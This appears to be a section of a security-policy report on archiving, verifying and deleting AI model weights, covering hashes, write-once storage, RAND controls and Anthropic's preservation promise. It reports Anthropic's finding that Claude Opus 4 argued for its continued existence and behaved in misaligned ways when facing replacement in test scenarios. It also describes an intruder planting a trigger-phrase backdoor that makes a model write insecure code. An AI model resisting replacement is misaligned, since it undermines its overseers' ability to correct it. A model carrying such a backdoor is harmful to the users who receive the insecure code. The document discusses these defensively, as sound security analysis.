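An archive can restore a model that an attacker has destroyed and help show whether someone has altered one. It can do this even for models still in service, whose weights it can't keep confidential. But both benefits require extra copies, which a thief can steal.

### Recovering destroyed weights

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. RAND reports that the WannaCry ransomware infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and that the NotPetya attack cost its victims more than $10 billion. NotPetya was a wiper, which destroys data, so paying the attackers would not have restored the files.

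Having many copies doesn't help if the attacker can reach them all. The shipping company Maersk had about 150 servers that managed staff logins and copied each other's data. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected. A developer with the same model on hundreds of serving machines could also lose all those copies at once if one administrator's login gives access to every machine, but an archive that this login can't open would survive.

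Retraining a model to replace lost weights could be very expensive. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Retraining also wouldn't produce exactly the same model, because training involves randomness.

Some attackers may want to destroy weights rather than sell them or demand a ransom. Thiergart and colleagues expect states to have strong reasons to stop their rivals from acquiring advanced models. They also suggest that accelerators could erase sensitive data when they detect physical tampering. This would stop a thief, but a saboteur could trigger the erasure deliberately, so the developer would need another copy elsewhere.

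Extra copies make loss less likely but theft more likely. The developer loses the model only if every copy is destroyed, whereas a thief needs just one. Suppose that each copy has a 2% chance per year of destruction and a 0.5% chance of theft, and that all these events are independent:

| Copies | Yearly chance of losing the model | Yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2% | 0.5% |
| Two | 0.04% | 1.0% |
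| Three | 0.0008% | 1.5% |

A second copy removes nearly all the risk of loss. A third reduces that risk very little further, but adds as much risk of theft as the second did. Extra copies still protect against a fire, but not against an intruder who can erase them all.

### Detecting altered weights

An intruder who can write to the active store might alter a model so that it writes insecure code whenever a request contains a particular phrase. The model's other answers might stay the same, so ordinary tests could miss the change. Comparing the weight file's hash with one recorded earlier would reveal it.

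RAND's catalogue of security controls recommends checking weights with hashes, checksums and digital signatures. A simple checksum catches accidental damage, but an attacker can often alter a file without changing its checksum. Cryptographic hashes are designed to make this infeasible. A digital signature protects the recorded hash, because an intruder can't sign a false hash without the developer's private key.

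A typical hash is 32 bytes long and doesn't reveal the weights. The developer can therefore keep it outside the archive and use it to check served copies every day without opening the archive. The active store's administrators must not be able to edit the hash, or an intruder with one of their logins could replace the weights and the hash together. At SL2, RAND asks developers to keep logs in a system that accepts new entries but allows no edits. Such a system would suit hashes too.

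A hash can show that a file has changed, but the developer needs a clean copy to repair it. For security software at SL3, RAND recommends keeping a read-only, hashed copy, which it calls a "gold image", and frequently comparing the software in use with it. An archived copy of the weights and its hash could serve the same purpose.

Comparing hashes works only between files that should be identical. A quantized build differs from the original model, so the developer has to record a separate hash for it. If an intruder altered a model before the developer archived and hashed it, restoring the archived copy would bring the altered model back. Keeping several dated copies makes it more likely that one is clean, but gives a thief more files to steal.

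### Write-once storage

Write-once storage prevents a file from being changed or deleted until a set date. Some systems enforce this in software, while some tapes and optical discs do it physically. Suppose a developer puts a retired model in write-once storage for five years, and an intruder steals an archive administrator's login. The table compares what the intruder can do with and without write-once storage.

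| Intruder's action | Ordinary archive | Write-once archive | Write-once archive with a key the intruder can't use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the weights with an altered file | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Delete the weights | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Copy the weights | Succeeds | Succeeds | Produces only an encrypted file |

Write-once storage protects integrity and availability, but not confidentiality. An integrity check wouldn't reveal the copying either.

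Encrypting the file stops a thief from reading it, but an intruder who destroys the only key makes the weights useless to the developer without touching the file. AWS waits at least seven days before deleting an encryption key, and customers can cancel the deletion during that time, but this helps only if somebody notices the request.

### Does a backup prevent theft?

RAND's catalogue lists regular backups of model weights in secure locations, mentioned earlier, as a control (MW.BR-1) against model theft, model extraction and supply chain attacks. According to the catalogue, backups help prevent unauthorised access, theft and replication, and ensure that the developer can recover.

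Backups help with recovery, but restoring a model doesn't remove the thief's copy, and each backup is another copy that could be stolen. The catalogue doesn't list model poisoning (tampering that changes a model's behaviour) among the threats that backups address, although a clean backup would be useful after such an attack.

The control makes more sense as advice on where to keep backups a developer would make anyway. A backup in a secure archive is harder to steal than one on a forgotten server. But the protection comes from measures such as encryption and isolation, which the catalogue lists separately.

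Backups can also reduce an extortionist's power. If attackers copy a model and delete the working copies, a developer with a backup doesn't have to pay to get the model back, but the attackers can still threaten to publish it.

RAND's shorter guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, lists six controls for model weights, covering access, encryption and storage on secure servers, but not backups. RAND doesn't explain the omission and refers readers to the full catalogue, so this isn't evidence that it has withdrawn its advice to keep backups. A developer concerned only with theft could reasonably follow the shorter list, but one that also fears sabotage needs backups.

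### Keep it running, archive it or delete it

A developer retiring a model can leave the weights in active storage, move them to an archive or delete them. The theft figures below assume the same illustrative yearly risks as earlier, 5% for active storage and 0.5% for an archive.

| | Keep active | Archive | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft over 20 years | 64% | 9.5% | None, if no copy survives |
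| Use by customers | Possible at once | Only after a return to service | Impossible |
| Research and investigation | Possible at once | After an approved retrieval | Only from old records and outputs |
| Main continuing cost | Machines to run it | Staff and secure storage | None |

One reason to keep old weights is that researchers may later develop better ways to study them. They could test whether a new method for finding hidden behaviours works on a model whose faults are already known. They could also compare old and new models to find out when a behaviour appeared.

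Weights can also be evidence. Suppose that in 2029 a company finds the same subtle security flaw in hundreds of programs that a 2026 model wrote. Old conversation logs would show what the model wrote, but not whether slightly different requests would also have produced the flaw. With the weights, investigators could run those requests and check whether the weights had been tampered with. An auditor could also repeat the developer's old safety tests to see whether the developer had reported the results accurately.

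A developer may also need to restore an older model if its replacement has a serious fault. This is most likely in the first weeks or months after the change, so it's a weak reason to keep a model for decades.

For all these uses, the developer needs the weights, the serving software, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the original settings and hardware that can run the model. If it keeps only the weights, it may be unable to run the model ten years later. It would be safer to store the software separately from the weights, because a thief who found everything in one place would get a complete working system.

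At an illustrative price of $1 per terabyte per month, storing a model the size of Kimi K3 would cost about $19 a year. Employing two people full-time to guard it, at $250,000 each, would cost $500,000 a year. They could look after fifty models almost as easily as one, though, so adding another model to an existing archive costs very little.

The risk of theft can matter much more than the cost of custody. At a 0.5% yearly risk of theft, the expected loss is $5,000 a year for a model whose theft would cause $1 million of harm, and $5 million a year for one whose theft would cause $1 billion. A modest benefit to research could therefore justify keeping a model that free alternatives have surpassed, but keeping one that is withheld because it is dangerous requires a much stronger reason.

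The developer could also set a deletion date. Keeping a model in the archive for five years instead of twenty would reduce the total chance of theft from 9.5% to about 2.5%, and would still cover the period when the developer is most likely to need it to restore service.

### Anthropic's promise to preserve weights

Anthropic's promise to preserve its released models, described earlier, dates from 4 November 2025. In the same statement, Anthropic gave four disadvantages of retiring models:

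- Some Claude models have acted harmfully in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, and resorted to "concerning misaligned behaviors" when it had no other options.
- Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable.
- Retirement restricts research on past models.
- Models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects. Anthropic calls this the most speculative concern.

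An archive lets researchers retrieve a model, but doesn't help users unless Anthropic returns the model to service. Keeping the weights would be enough to address the concern about behaviour in tests if models are less likely to resist replacement when they know their weights will be kept. Anthropic's statement includes no experiment that tests this.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and values the company wants its models to have, describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. According to The Decoder, the constitution also repeats the promise to preserve weights. Uncertainty about a model's moral status is a reason not to delete its weights, because deletion is irreversible. Theft is also irreversible, however, and if a model does have interests, a thief could harm them by running or retraining a stolen copy.

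Anthropic calls preservation a small, low-cost step that allows it to make old models available again. Storing the weights does cost little, but the statement doesn't cover the risk of theft.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the promise for going further than anything he had seen from other AI labs. He added that much more was needed to preserve access to old models as well as their weights.

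Anthropic took a step in that direction with Claude Opus 3, the retired model it still runs. On 25 February 2026, it said that all paid users of its Claude website could use the model, as could API customers who requested access. It described this as progress towards preservation that could work on a larger scale. If it extends this access to more models, more old weights will have to stay in active storage, where an archive can't protect them from theft.

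Under the original promise, Anthropic could still delete an intermediate checkpoint or an unreleased model that its staff had barely used, but not a dangerous unreleased model that they had used extensively. The promise also doesn't specify who would guard the weights if the company closed, when its security staff might leave too.

### Deleting a model by destroying its key

Destroying a model's encryption key, known as cryptographic erase, makes the encrypted weights unreadable even in write-once storage, where the file can't be deleted before its retention date. The developer still has to erase any unencrypted copies of the weights and any spare keys.

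The key must also be too long for anyone to guess. At SL2, RAND requires encryption with at least 256-bit strength. An attacker trying a billion billion keys per second would need about 2 × 10⁵¹ years on average to find a 256-bit key. A large quantum computer could in theory reduce the key's strength to roughly that of a 128-bit key, which would still be impractical to guess. This margin matters because a thief can keep the encrypted file for decades and wait for better computers.

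With envelope encryption, the developer has to destroy the key-encryption key to make every encrypted copy of the weights unreadable. Erasing the developer's copy of the data key isn't enough, because an encrypted copy normally sits beside the weights and a thief who copied the archive may have both. Destroying the key-encryption key works only if nobody has kept an unencrypted copy of the data key from an earlier retrieval. Each model that the developer may want to delete separately therefore needs its own key-encryption key.

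If the developer has split the key so that any k of n shares can rebuild it, it must destroy at least n − k + 1 shares to make the key unrecoverable. That means two shares under a two-of-three rule and three under a three-of-five rule. Destroying every share is safer because a holder might secretly have kept a copy. A key that has never left a hardware-protected store is easier to delete with confidence, since the developer doesn't have to rely on people to erase their copies.

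### Keys that nobody can recover

Under RAND's irrecoverable key policy at SL5, losing a key means losing the weights. The policy removes a route for attackers, because anyone who can use a key recovery system can use it to steal the key. It also makes deletion more reliable, because a destroyed key can't be recovered.

The policy fits RAND's wider rule at SL5 that security takes priority over availability. Losing a key to an active model may cause only an outage if other copies remain readable, but losing the key to a retired model's only archived copy has the same effect as deleting the model.

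Relying on a single key could make a promise to preserve weights difficult to keep. If the developer has a 1% chance per year of losing its only key, it has an 18% chance of losing the model within twenty years. A recovery service would reduce this risk, but would give a thief another way to get the weights.

Splitting the key offers a compromise. Suppose any two of three holders can rebuild it, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of losing their share. If nobody replaces lost shares, the chance of losing the model within twenty years is about 9%. If the holders check their shares every year and replace any that are missing, the chance falls to about 0.6%. To replace a share, the remaining holders have to rebuild the key and split it again, which briefly exposes the whole key.

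This arrangement arguably complies with RAND's policy, because combining two shares is the normal way to open the archive, not an alternative to it, and nobody can recover the key if two shares are lost. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest splitting keys to enforce two-person approval. Their first draft includes none of NIST's contingency planning controls, which cover backups, although they say SL5 will also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines.

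A developer could use different arrangements for different models. It could split the key to a retired model that it has promised to preserve, and check the shares every year. For a dangerous withheld model that it would rather lose than see stolen, it could require every share to rebuild the key and keep no spare.
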